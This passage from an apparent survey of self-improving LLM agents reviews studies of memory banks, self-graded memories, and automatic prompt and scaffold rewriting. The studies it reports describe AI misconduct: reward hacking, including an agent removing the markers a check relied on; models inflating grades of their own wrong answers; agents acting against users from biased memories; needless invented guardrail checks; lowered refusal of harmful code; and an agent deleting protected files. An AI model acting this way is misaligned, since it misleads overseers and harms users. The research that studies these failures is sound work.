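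Held-out tasks are a better test of what an agent can carry over. With the memory bank frozen after training, MemRL averaged 79.4% on unseen tasks from four benchmarks, compared with 76.5% for retrieval by similarity alone and 70.9% without memory. Most of the gain came from having related experience, and using utility in retrieval added about three points.

### Gains that depend on the order of the tasks

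Ye and colleagues at Salesforce reran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three web benchmarks with GPT-5-mini, repeating each experiment three times. They gave the memory writer the benchmark's own evaluation of each attempt because they had found model judges too noisy.

In the default task order, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena from 54.8% to 56.3%, and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 54.1%. ReasoningBank's gain may well be due to chance (p = 0.23). These results may differ from the original ones partly because the baseline was stronger, since GPT-5-mini without memory already did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with ReasoningBank.

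WebArena's default task order runs roughly from easy to hard. The agent without memory passes about 75% of the earliest tasks, but fewer than 40% of those after about the 150th. An agent that learns as it goes therefore starts with tasks it can usually do, so its first lessons are mostly sound. Real users do not sort their requests this way. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored on average 4.5 points below the agent without memory. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that also requires understanding images, ReasoningBank was less sensitive to the order, but Agent Workflow Memory again did much worse.

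Memory also made results less repeatable. The spread between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. A lucky or unlucky early attempt changes what the memory bank contains, and later attempts build on it. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but a gain of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that memory helps.

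Most of these losses came from the lessons rather than from bad scoring, because the agents had the benchmark's verdicts. ReasoningBank often produced lessons that recommended using a website's API, an interface for programs, although the agent could only operate a browser. It also produced lessons that advised asking the user for confirmation. No user was there to reply, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

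A bad method can earn a good score. In one task, the map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to pass, and the formula entered the memory bank as a success. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent retrieved the formula for later tasks. The agent had stored a lesson about the method, although the score, which was correct, measured only the answer.

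The researchers then also gave the memory writer the benchmark's scoring criteria, error messages from the browser, and a prompt that ruled out using APIs or asking for confirmation. This raised ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order. Across the shuffled orders, by the researchers' count, it recovered 31% of the loss, but the agent still did worse than without memory. A deployed agent could have the error messages and the clearer prompt, but it would seldom have the scoring criteria.

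### Repeated attempts as a baseline

Memory systems often use extra attempts and model calls to build their banks, and that computation could go to something simpler, such as retrying the task. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured plain retries on four WebArena sites. GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. The researchers argue that a memory method should beat direct retries given the same feedback and success criterion.

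Their own system, Hippo, makes eight attempts at each learning task and compares them before it writes anything to memory. A judge flags every attempt that failed or that succeeded for the wrong reasons, which is meant to catch cases like the haversine estimate. A model then identifies what separated good attempts from bad ones. If the new lesson overlaps or conflicts with stored ones, Hippo replaces the old entry with one that states when the advice applies.

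| Method, on WebArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% | 33.8% | 39.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 64.0% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 35.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 64.4% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 37.3% |
| Hippo | 72.9% | 42.5% | 46.4% | 43.6% |

The two older methods again perform close to the agent without memory, which supports the Salesforce result. Hippo gains between 7 and 9 points with every model. On the four sites of the retry experiment, it succeeds in about 71.8% of single attempts, slightly below the 73.6% chance of at least one success in eight plain attempts. A user who can recognise a correct result might as well retry, but Hippo is better if the first answer needs to be right. A fairer comparison would also give Hippo eight attempts.

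### Memory that wears down performance

Song, Wu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a long series of programming tasks. At intervals they tested the agent on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. With Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, its scores improved at first, then declined, and eventually fell below those of the agent without memory on both sets, while the memory banks kept growing. After 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than with either of the other methods. Hippo's memory held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank.

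New entries may crowd out useful older ones, and wrong entries may mislead the agent repeatedly. The experiment does not separate these causes, and it covers only one model and one order of tasks. It does show that deletion helps, because a version of Hippo that only added entries scored 14 points lower on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones.

Letting the model repeatedly rewrite and merge its memory entries was worse still. On WebArena, Hippo scored 72.9% when it could add and delete entries, and 70.1% when it could only add them. A version that could also repeatedly rewrite and merge entries scored 54.6%, almost ten points below having no memory. The section on automatic rewriting covers a similar risk in instruction files that a model keeps revising.

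Good entries can still help a great deal on later tasks. In one WebArena task, the agent had to create a project on the code-hosting site and add two members. Seven of eight attempts failed, apparently because the agent followed a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" that led to a help page. Hippo recorded where the real control was. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks, none of which it had ever completed without memory. The lesson was a fact about the website that general ability could not supply. Broad advice may help much less. The Hippo paper cites an experiment in which replacing condensed lessons with meaningless symbols did not consistently lower success.

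### Agents that grade their own memories

In the last two experiments, the benchmarks could supply the memory writer with the outcome of each attempt. Most deployed agents have no such source of outcomes and depend on a model to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

Saving a judge's feedback can work well when the goal is to satisfy that judge. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), a model judge graded writing tasks against hidden criteria, such as a preference for an unusual poetic style. The agent saved the judge's comments in files and consulted them later. Its final scores in a series of 12 mixed tasks averaged 0.78, compared with 0.52 without memory or feedback. The same judge provided both the feedback and the scores, so the gain shows that the agent learned what this judge rewards. That may be enough for matters of style, but not for questions of fact.

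*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied factual memories that the agent itself had graded. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers caution against ranking the models by these figures, because they did not check all the answers in the same way.

The share of errors a model accepts can understate the damage. In a bank of 300 answers by Haiku, the model had marked 144 as correct, but only 15 of those were. (Haiku therefore accepted at least 45% of its errors there, so the 31% must come from a different or larger set.) When right answers are rare, even moderate leniency leaves many wrong answers among those marked correct, as it did for the retrying agent on hard tasks.

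Adjusting all the scores by one rule does not help. If a right answer and a wrong answer both have a score of 1, any formula based only on the score will give them the same result. Separating them requires new information about each memory.

### Why the verifier needs different errors

One remedy is to have a stronger model, preferably from another company, check the memory bank. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on Haiku's answers. They measured how well each verifier's scores agreed with the truth and how strongly its errors correlated with Haiku's. They then lowered the scores of memories that each verifier rated as doubtful. Before this correction, the memory scores correlated with the truth at 0.22.

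| Verifier | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Memory scores and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers by Haiku | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

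The larger GPT models were more accurate judges than the smallest one, but they tended to misjudge the same answers as Haiku. Averaging the judges did not remove their shared errors, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. The verifier that consulted external evidence did far better. The later section on drift under model judges covers errors that an author and a judge share.

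The algebra shows why independence matters. Let b be the error in a memory's score, and ν the verifier's error on the same memory. Moving the score a fraction α of the way towards the verifier's changes the error to

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν

If the verifier makes exactly the same error, then ν = b and nothing changes. In general, part of the verifier's error follows the agent's and part does not, so that ν = βb + η with η uncorrelated with b. The variance of the error after correction is then

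Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η)

Suppose Var(b) = 1 and Var(η) = 0.5. The best choice of α removes two thirds of the variance when β = 0, but only 7% when β = 0.8. When β is 1 or more, every correction increases the variance.

A useful verifier has to be informative as well as independent, and Asadolahi and colleagues require both. Haiku's repeated answers had errors almost uncorrelated with its original grades, but they hardly improved the bank because they carried so little information about the truth. Measuring these properties before deployment still requires a sample of known answers. The evidence also covers only factual questions, for which looking things up is an unusually good check.

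### How wrong memories accumulate

Asadolahi and colleagues also model what happens when the agent reads its own mistakes and then writes more. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is

e(p) = e₀ + κp

where e₀ is its error rate with a clean bank, and κ, the coupling, measures how much wrong memories harm it. The grader accepts wrong answers with probability ℓ and right ones with probability s. Among newly accepted memories, the wrong share is therefore

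q(p) = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

This is the earlier formula for an agent that retries until its evaluator accepts, applied to wrong answers instead of right ones. Here, unlike before, e depends on the memories the grader has already accepted.

This example uses invented values of e₀ = 0.4, ℓ = 0.5, s = 0.9 and κ = 0.38. With a clean bank, the agent gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong. The grader accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 54 of the 60 right ones, so 20 of 74 trusted memories are wrong, or 27%. The share would stay at 27% without feedback, but feedback raises the agent's error rate to about 50%, and the next batch of trusted memories is 36% wrong. Later batches reach 39% and 40%, and the share settles at 41%, with the agent failing on 56% of tasks.

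The result is very sensitive to the coupling:

| Coupling κ | Final share of trusted memories that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 33% |
| 0.38 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 83% |

Just above 0.6, the only stable level left is 100%, so the bank fills entirely with wrong answers. A real bank may not follow this pattern exactly, because the model assumes a constant stream of similar tasks and treats all wrong memories as equally harmful.

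Asadolahi and colleagues tested these ideas on a working agent using BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved four similar memories along with their self-assigned grades. Accuracy was 52.4% without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory, a small gain despite the inflated grades.

A corrected version reached 56.9%. It ran the stored queries and flagged as unreliable any that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. These checks need no reference answer. They missed many mistakes, but 90% of the memories they flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all memories. The gain over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one task order and 3.9 in the other, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. However, two task orders are a small sample, given how much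 order affected results on WebArena.

The measured coupling on BIRD was 0.38. From that and the measured grading rates, the model predicts that 45% of trusted memories will be wrong, or 28% if there is no feedback. The actual share was 42%. This is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the 28% assumes an agent that errs on only 32% of questions, as it did when it retrieved no trusted mistakes. An agent without memory erred on 47.6%, and if it graded itself as leniently, about 43% of its accepted answers would be wrong even without feedback. On BIRD, bad memories therefore seem to have cancelled much of the benefit that correct ones could have brought, without making the agent worse than it was with no memory.

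The coupling may be overstated, because similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons, and an agent that retrieves wrong answers to them may fail even if it ignores those answers. The relationship held within each of BIRD's three difficulty levels, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Asadolahi and colleagues also estimated that retrieving eight memories instead of one lowers the error rate with clean memories from 41% to 31%, but raises the coupling from 0.15 to 0.44, so wrong memories do more harm.

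### Shortcuts that please the user

An accurate memory of what earned a reward can still mislead an agent. For example, a customer-service agent that remembers that refunds earned high ratings may start offering refunds nobody asked for, against the interests of the company it acts for.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave agents a hand-written record of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the record led the agent to reassure a user who had been shot and to suggest deep breathing. Top models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the record against the interests of users or principals in more than 60% of cases. Without the record, none of the seven models acted against those interests in any case.

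Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, the test shows what a biased memory can do, but not how often one develops. They also ran a simulation in which Qwen2.5-72B served customers for 100 rounds and built up its own memory. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The size of the drop is uncertain because each check used only ten test requests, but the timing fits the explanation that this entry caused it. A memory can therefore pass regular safety checks for a long time and fail soon after a single bad entry.

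Even memories of ordinary work can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from three rounds of software repair. With these strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. An instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the rate to 66.9%. In the tests of shortcuts, the same kind of instruction reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

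In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the shortcut test on much smaller models whose weights changed during training. Qwen3-8B resisted the shortcut in 61.0% of cases before training and in 34.1% after a round of self-directed training on coding and mathematics. Resistance rose to 73.2% when another model reviewed each stage of the training and its comments were added to the prompts, but was 43.9% when the prompt contained only fixed safety rules. The scores move in steps of about 2.4 points, which suggests about 40 cases, so small differences mean little. The drop from 61.0% to 34.1% is large enough to matter for run-time methods too, because a memory bank that is safe with one version of a model may not be safe with the next.

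## Automatic rewriting of prompts and scaffolds

An agent's standing instructions and program code affect every task, whereas a memory entry affects only the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. In automatic rewriting, a language model reads scored attempts and proposes a new version of the instructions or code. The method keeps the new version if it scores better on a set of practice tasks, called the development set.

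Best-of-N requires an accurate score for each attempt. Automatic rewriting also requires that the average score on the development set, often a few dozen tasks, predict success on new tasks.

Two earlier methods supplied the main ideas. OPRO (Optimization by Prompting, 2023) shows a model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. The scores show which instruction did best, but not why. TextGrad (2024) passes written criticism backwards through a system, from the final output to each prompt that contributed to it, much as backpropagation passes gradients back through a neural network.

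### GEPA: evolving a prompt from written feedback

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written criticism with an evolutionary search. The developer supplies a system with one or more prompts, a set of tasks, an evaluator and a budget of attempts. GEPA divides the tasks into learning tasks and comparison tasks, then proceeds as follows:

1. It scores the original prompts on every comparison task. They are the first candidate in a pool.
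2. It picks a candidate from the pool and one of that candidate's prompts to change.
3. The system attempts a small batch of learning tasks. The evaluator returns a score and, where possible, text such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet criteria.
4. A model reads the prompt, the trajectories and the feedback, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new prompt.
5. The system repeats the batch with the new prompt. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards the prompt.
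6. If the score rises, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every comparison task.
7. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the comparison tasks.

One system in the paper answers questions by searching for documents twice. In its original prompt, the only instruction for the second search was to produce a query. The rewritten prompt includes instructions to look for what the first search missed and to avoid rephrasing the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

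In step 2, GEPA picks a candidate at random, with odds proportional to the number of comparison tasks on which it is best. Suppose prompt A solves the first three of four tasks, prompt B solves only the fourth, and prompt C solves only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task, then picks A three times in four and B one time in four. A search that always built on A, which has the best average, might never discover what B does right. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the candidate with the best average.

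GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score on held-out test tasks from 45.2 to 54.9 across six benchmarks. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights, raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. However, GRPO scored higher on the AIME-2025 mathematics problems, with 38.0 against GEPA's 32.0. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.2 points and TextGrad gained 6.1.

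A prompt can match or beat the original in development and still do worse on the test. With the prompt from a GEPA variant that also merges prompts from different branches of the search, Qwen3 8B scored 28.2 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 36.9 with the original prompt. GEPA returns the prompt with the highest development score, and the original was one of the candidates, so the returned prompt's development score must have been at least as high as the original's.

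The search optimizes for whatever the evaluator rewards. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, GEPA found an instruction that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The instruction still described the task correctly but also contained trivia about honey, rivers and dolphins.

### ACE: an instruction file that grows by entries

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that prompt optimisers tend to produce short, general instructions and lose details that agents need. They also describe a more abrupt loss, which they call context collapse. In one run on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, an older method had the model rewrite its entire notes file after each task. At step 60 the file held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%,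 below the 63.7% an agent scored without notes.

Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the whole file. The file is a list of short entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. The same model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task with the file in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory and any feedback, and extracts lessons.
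3. The curator turns the lessons into a few new entries or corrections.

Ordinary code then merges these changes into the file, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates. The model cannot erase the file in one step, but a wrong lesson can still enter it.

The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.1. In FiNER, the model labels terms in financial documents with one of 139 tags, and in Formula, it calculates financial quantities.

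| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instructions | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, with correct answers | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE before deployment, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE before deployment, without correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE during use, without correct answers | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

The AppWorld column averages four completion rates, and its last figure comes from an agent that started with a file prepared in advance. The agent scored 56.1 when it started with an empty file.

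On AppWorld, ACE loses little without correct answers, because the agent can see whether its code runs. The agent gets no such evidence when labelling, and on FiNER the agent that updated its file during use scored 3.4 points lower than the agent without a file. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading feedback. Formula is a partial exception, since the agent gained 11 points without correct answers.

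### Limits on what an instruction file can learn

A scaffold that a model has rewritten can fall short of the ideal for three reasons, which Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, write as a sum:

shortfall = approximation error + generalisation error + optimisation error

The approximation error is what remains even with the best scaffold of the permitted kind. The generalisation error arises because the version that looks best on limited feedback may not be the best on future tasks. The optimisation error arises if the rewriting procedure fails to find the version that looks best on that feedback.

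They measured all three with Claude Haiku 4.5 in an extension of AppWorld, where program code checks whether the agent respects a user's preferences. Stating a preference in the prompt was enough for simple habits: violations of a rule about signing text messages fell from 100% to 0%. But when the agent had to work out which payment card the user usually chose, it still went wrong 78% of the time after reading the rule. Violations fell to 0% when program code worked out the card and filled it in. Rewording the instructions seems unlikely to fix this kind of error.

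The second experiment varied the number of learned notes in the context. Without notes, the agent violated 77% of the preferences that applied. With ten notes it violated 20%, but with 20 to 150 notes it violated 25% to 27%, even though every note concerned a preference that counted.

Gan and colleagues explain the reversal with a simplified model. A user has *d* preferences, the file has room for *L* notes, and the agent receives *n* pieces of feedback, each correct with probability ½ + γ. The expected shortfall is then at most

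max(0, d − L)/d + L exp(−2γ²⌊n/L⌋)

The first term is the share of preferences that the file leaves out. The second grows because more notes share the same feedback. With 10 preferences and 300 pieces of feedback, 80% of them correct, the bound is 0.50 for 5 notes, 0.05 for 10 and 0.41 for 15. The formula is an upper limit, so it shows that the trade-off can occur, not that it caused the measured rise. The experiment used a fixed pool of notes and repeated some of them in the longer files, so interference between notes in a long context could explain the result equally well.

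In the third experiment, several methods updated their scaffolds over 24 interactions. A version of ACE reduced the violation rate from 88% to about 48%, with most of the drop in the first six interactions. An agent that read the correct preferences had a rate of 7%. Part of the gap between 48% and 7% exists because the feedback left out some details of two of the five preferences.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

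Code can add tools, checks and control over each step, whereas instructions can only select among things the model already does. In most systems, one program optimises another, but a coding agent can also edit the code of its own scaffold. Ren and colleagues date early work on concrete algorithms for this kind of self-modification to 1987, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described systems that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves. His Gödel machine of 2003 is a theoretical design that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected utility.

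Nobody can supply such proofs for ordinary software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tests its changes on coding benchmarks. It keeps an archive of agents and picks one in each round to study records of its own failed attempts and modify its own code. The new agent attempts benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it still works as a coding agent. Weaker versions can stay, since a later improvement may build on them. Over the run, success rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for editing files and a step for reviewing proposed patches. The SWE-bench score also guided the search, so part of that gain may be specific to the benchmark.

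In a separate experiment, the developers asked the system to fix a fault in which the agent sometimes reported using a tool that it had not used. An automatic check for the fault relied on markers in the record of each attempt. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score, although the fault remained. Prompt rewriting rarely allows this form of reward hacking, which was possible here because the system could revise code that the check depended on.

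### Separate signals for the inner and outer loops

One precaution is to choose between versions of an agent by a score that the agent never sees while it works. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built such a system at the company Weco AI. It has two loops:

- In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. It sees a public score for each version and submits one version when its money runs out.
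- In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system grades each rewritten agent by how well its submissions do on private data, averaged over a fixed set of tasks. It adopts a rewrite only if this grade beats the best so far.

Exploiting a quirk of the public score helps an inner agent in the outer loop only if the quirk also raises the private score. Every version has the same budget, so a rewrite cannot score higher by using a larger one.

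In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and adopted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used for selection. However, an earlier version, adopted at step 47, did better than the final one on two of the four, so later rises in the grade did not always bring better results on other benchmarks.

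The researchers then tested for reward hacking on a type of task not used in the selection. Each agent wrote faster routines for graphics processors and saw only how fast each routine ran in isolation. The researchers inserted the routines into the training of complete models and measured how much of the speed-up remained. Across 38 combinations of routine and model, the original agent hacked the reward in 55%, the agent from step 47 and the engineers' agent each in 39%, and the final agent in 32%.

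These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the final agent leads the engineers' agent by only three cases. Srikanth and colleagues state that the results do not show which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that private data will decide the score. Another safeguard, a penalty on suspiciously high scores, never changed which solution the agent chose. The experiment also had no version in which both loops used the same signal, so it cannot show that using separate signals caused the decline.

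The study also does not establish that an improved agent is better at making further improvements. When the researchers used the agent from step 47 to run the outer loop, three runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the engineers' agent ran it. They call this comparison inconclusive.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

Choosing the best of many rewrites inflates the winning score even if the evaluator is perfect. Suppose an agent solves any task 60% of the time, and a model proposes 20 rewrites that don't change that rate. On a development set of 50 tasks, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on average, by luck. The best of 100 will score about 77%. With 500 tasks, the best of 20 will score about 64%.

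A rewrite can score well on the development tasks by luck, but also by picking up details specific to those tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes scaffolds that acquire rules for individual tasks and respond to particular keywords. It cites an experiment in which unrestricted rewriting got the highest development score but almost no gain on other benchmarks, and more than doubled the text the agent processed per task.

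These are all cases of overfitting, where the agent solves the development tasks but the improvement does not extend to others. In reward hacking, the score is inaccurate even for the attempts it was computed on, so the two problems require different tests.

| | Success on the development tasks | Score on new tasks, same evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Real | Falls back |
| Reward hacking | Lower than the score indicates | May stay high |

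If a rewritten prompt teaches the agent to flatter a model judge, the flattery will probably also work on new tasks scored by the same judge, so detecting it requires a different evaluator. A rewrite can also exploit the evaluator and overfit to the tasks at the same time. For example, a coding agent that stores the expected outputs of the visible tests hasn't solved the original tasks and fails on new ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) measures overfitting by disabling the shortcuts it detects in a rewritten scaffold and recording how far the score drops, but this misses any shortcuts it doesn't detect.

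Overfitting can erase the entire gain from rewriting a scaffold. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, into 45 tasks for rewriting the scaffold, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. On those 34 tasks, the rewritten scaffold changed the score by +1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and −1.4 for GPT-5.4 mini. A test this small could miss a true gain of a few points, but a large gain is unlikely.

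They also compared rewriting with simpler uses of the same number of attempts. Without access to the tests, the agent solved 68.2% of the tasks with the original scaffold and 67.4% with the rewritten one. When it made five attempts and chose the one it judged best, it solved 72.3%. Like the repeated attempts that rivalled memory systems, this is a baseline that any rewriting method should have to beat.

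Rewriting did much better in long games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The games give detailed feedback, and the agent revises its scaffold only for the game it is playing, so the revisions don't have to work on other tasks. GEPA can be used in the same way, with the tasks the user wants solved as its development set. The aim is then to fit those tasks closely, and the main remaining danger is reward hacking.

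When the scaffold does have to serve new tasks, a common safeguard is to accept a change only if it does not reduce performance on tasks other than those that prompted it. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, apply this check to edits of an agent's memory. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so that an edit has to work for all of them. The check becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each decision based on its tasks makes them a little more like development tasks.

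### Fixes for failures that never happened

A rewriting model can also misread its evidence even when the score is correct. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a simple board game and asked which protective checks to add to the player's scaffold. One check blocked violations of an unspecified "special rule". The score was the share of games without a failure. In the main experiment every move was legal, so the score was already perfect and the right answer was to add no checks.

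When the records had no noticeable pattern, the models added the special-rule check in none of 60 runs. When some games happened to contain repeated moves to the same square, they added it in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not occurred. Real board games have rules about repetition, and the models seem to have assumed that one applied. Three other patterns, with no counterpart in familiar games, produced no false alarms in 180 runs. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two models never added the check.

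In a single round, the effect disappeared when the instructions stated that the list of rules was complete, or when they no longer presupposed a failure. It returned under neutral instructions when the models worked in a loop that could add checks but not remove them, so the false check stayed once it was added.

The needless check could not raise the score and changed no result in the game, so it is neither reward hacking nor overfitting. It might do more harm in a working agent. Shah and Kathrotia note that such rules slow the agent down and clutter its context. Comparing scores before and after a change will not detect these rules. The method would have to confirm that the failure occurred before accepting a fix.

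### The five questions applied to rewriting

1. Who or what produces the signal? In the experiments above it is mostly reference answers, tests or the outcome of running code. A model then interprets the signal, and nothing scores its interpretation directly. The needless checks in the board game came from a false diagnosis under a perfect score.

2. Does the signal exist at deployment? It need not, if the developer optimises the instructions in advance and then leaves them alone. This is a real advantage over retrying or best-of-N. An agent that keeps revising its instructions during use needs a reliable signal the whole time, as the loss on FiNER shows.

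3. What form does it take? As with revising a single attempt, a number alone gives the model little to work with. Shah and Kathrotia report that when optimisers received only scores or brief summaries, the search stalled near its starting point, while access to full trajectories let them find recurring faults.

4. Does the signal stay accurate on the outputs that optimisation reaches? Each accepted version is the starting point for the next, so errors that raise the score can build up over many rounds. A developer has to check twice, on fresh tasks for overfitting and with a different evaluator for reward hacking.

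5. Can the agent influence the signal, or does the evaluator share the agent's errors? An agent that edits its own code may be able to reach the logs and scripts that determine its score. The Darwin Gödel Machine disabled a check in this way. In the Weco experiment, a scoring script failed every test case whenever one of them failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. That change was a legitimate repair, but it shows that the agent's code could affect how the private score came out.

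## Drift when a model or an audience supplies the score

Suppose an agent writes a charity's social media posts. Before each new post, it reads the earlier ones and the number of clicks each got. If angry posts got the most clicks, the next one will probably be angrier. The feedback in the context is enough to push the agent towards whatever its audience rewards, even though its weights and instructions stay the same. When this raises the proxy reward (here, clicks) but undermines what the user wants, researchers call it in-context reward hacking.

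Revision can move an agent's output further from what it would normally write than resampling can. In best-of-N, every attempt starts from the same context, so the hundredth attempt is on average no more extreme than the first. In a revision loop, each draft starts from the previous one, and most changes carry over because models tend to repeat what is in their context, as the experiments with false scores showed. If the feedback favours the same kind of change every time, a few small steps can lead to a text that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

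### Two definitions of in-context reward hacking

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) defines reward hacking as a divergence between the scores that an evaluator and a group of people give the same work, using the same criteria. It occurs if the evaluator's scores keep rising while the human scores stall or fall.

Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, were concerned with harmful side effects that arise while an agent pursues its objective. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, express this as a pair of conditions:

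H(τₜ) > H(τ₁) and S(τₜ) < S(τ₁)

Here τ₁ is the trajectory after the first step and τₜ the trajectory after step *t*. H is how well a trajectory serves the stated goal, and S is how safe it is.

If the charity used a language model to predict clicks, the predictions might rise while real clicks did not, so two scores for the same quality would diverge. If real clicks rose because the posts insulted people, the agent would have met its objective but caused harm that the objective did not measure. A perfect count of clicks would prevent the first problem but not the second. Researchers who study side effects also have to decide which harms to measure, so they can miss harms they did not think of. But if the true objective covers everything the charity cares about, clicks are only a proxy for it, and both cases are ordinary reward hacking.

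A gap between two scores does not by itself show drift. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant. A judge that gives every essay two points too many still ranks the essays correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. A clearer sign of trouble is a step in an actual run where the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, which is the condition in Skalse and colleagues' formal test.

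### More engaging and more toxic tweets

An agent can respond to feedback by revising its output (output refinement) or by changing how it acts (policy refinement). According to Wan and colleagues, *Feedback Loops* found harm in both. GPT-4 made tweets more toxic when it revised them to attract engagement, and a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment with the original topics and prompts, as a baseline for their own safety method. The model wrote a tweet, then repeatedly read its latest version and revised it to increase engagement. GPT-3.5, rather than real readers, compared the tweets for engagement, and Google's Perspective API, an automatic text classifier, rated their toxicity.

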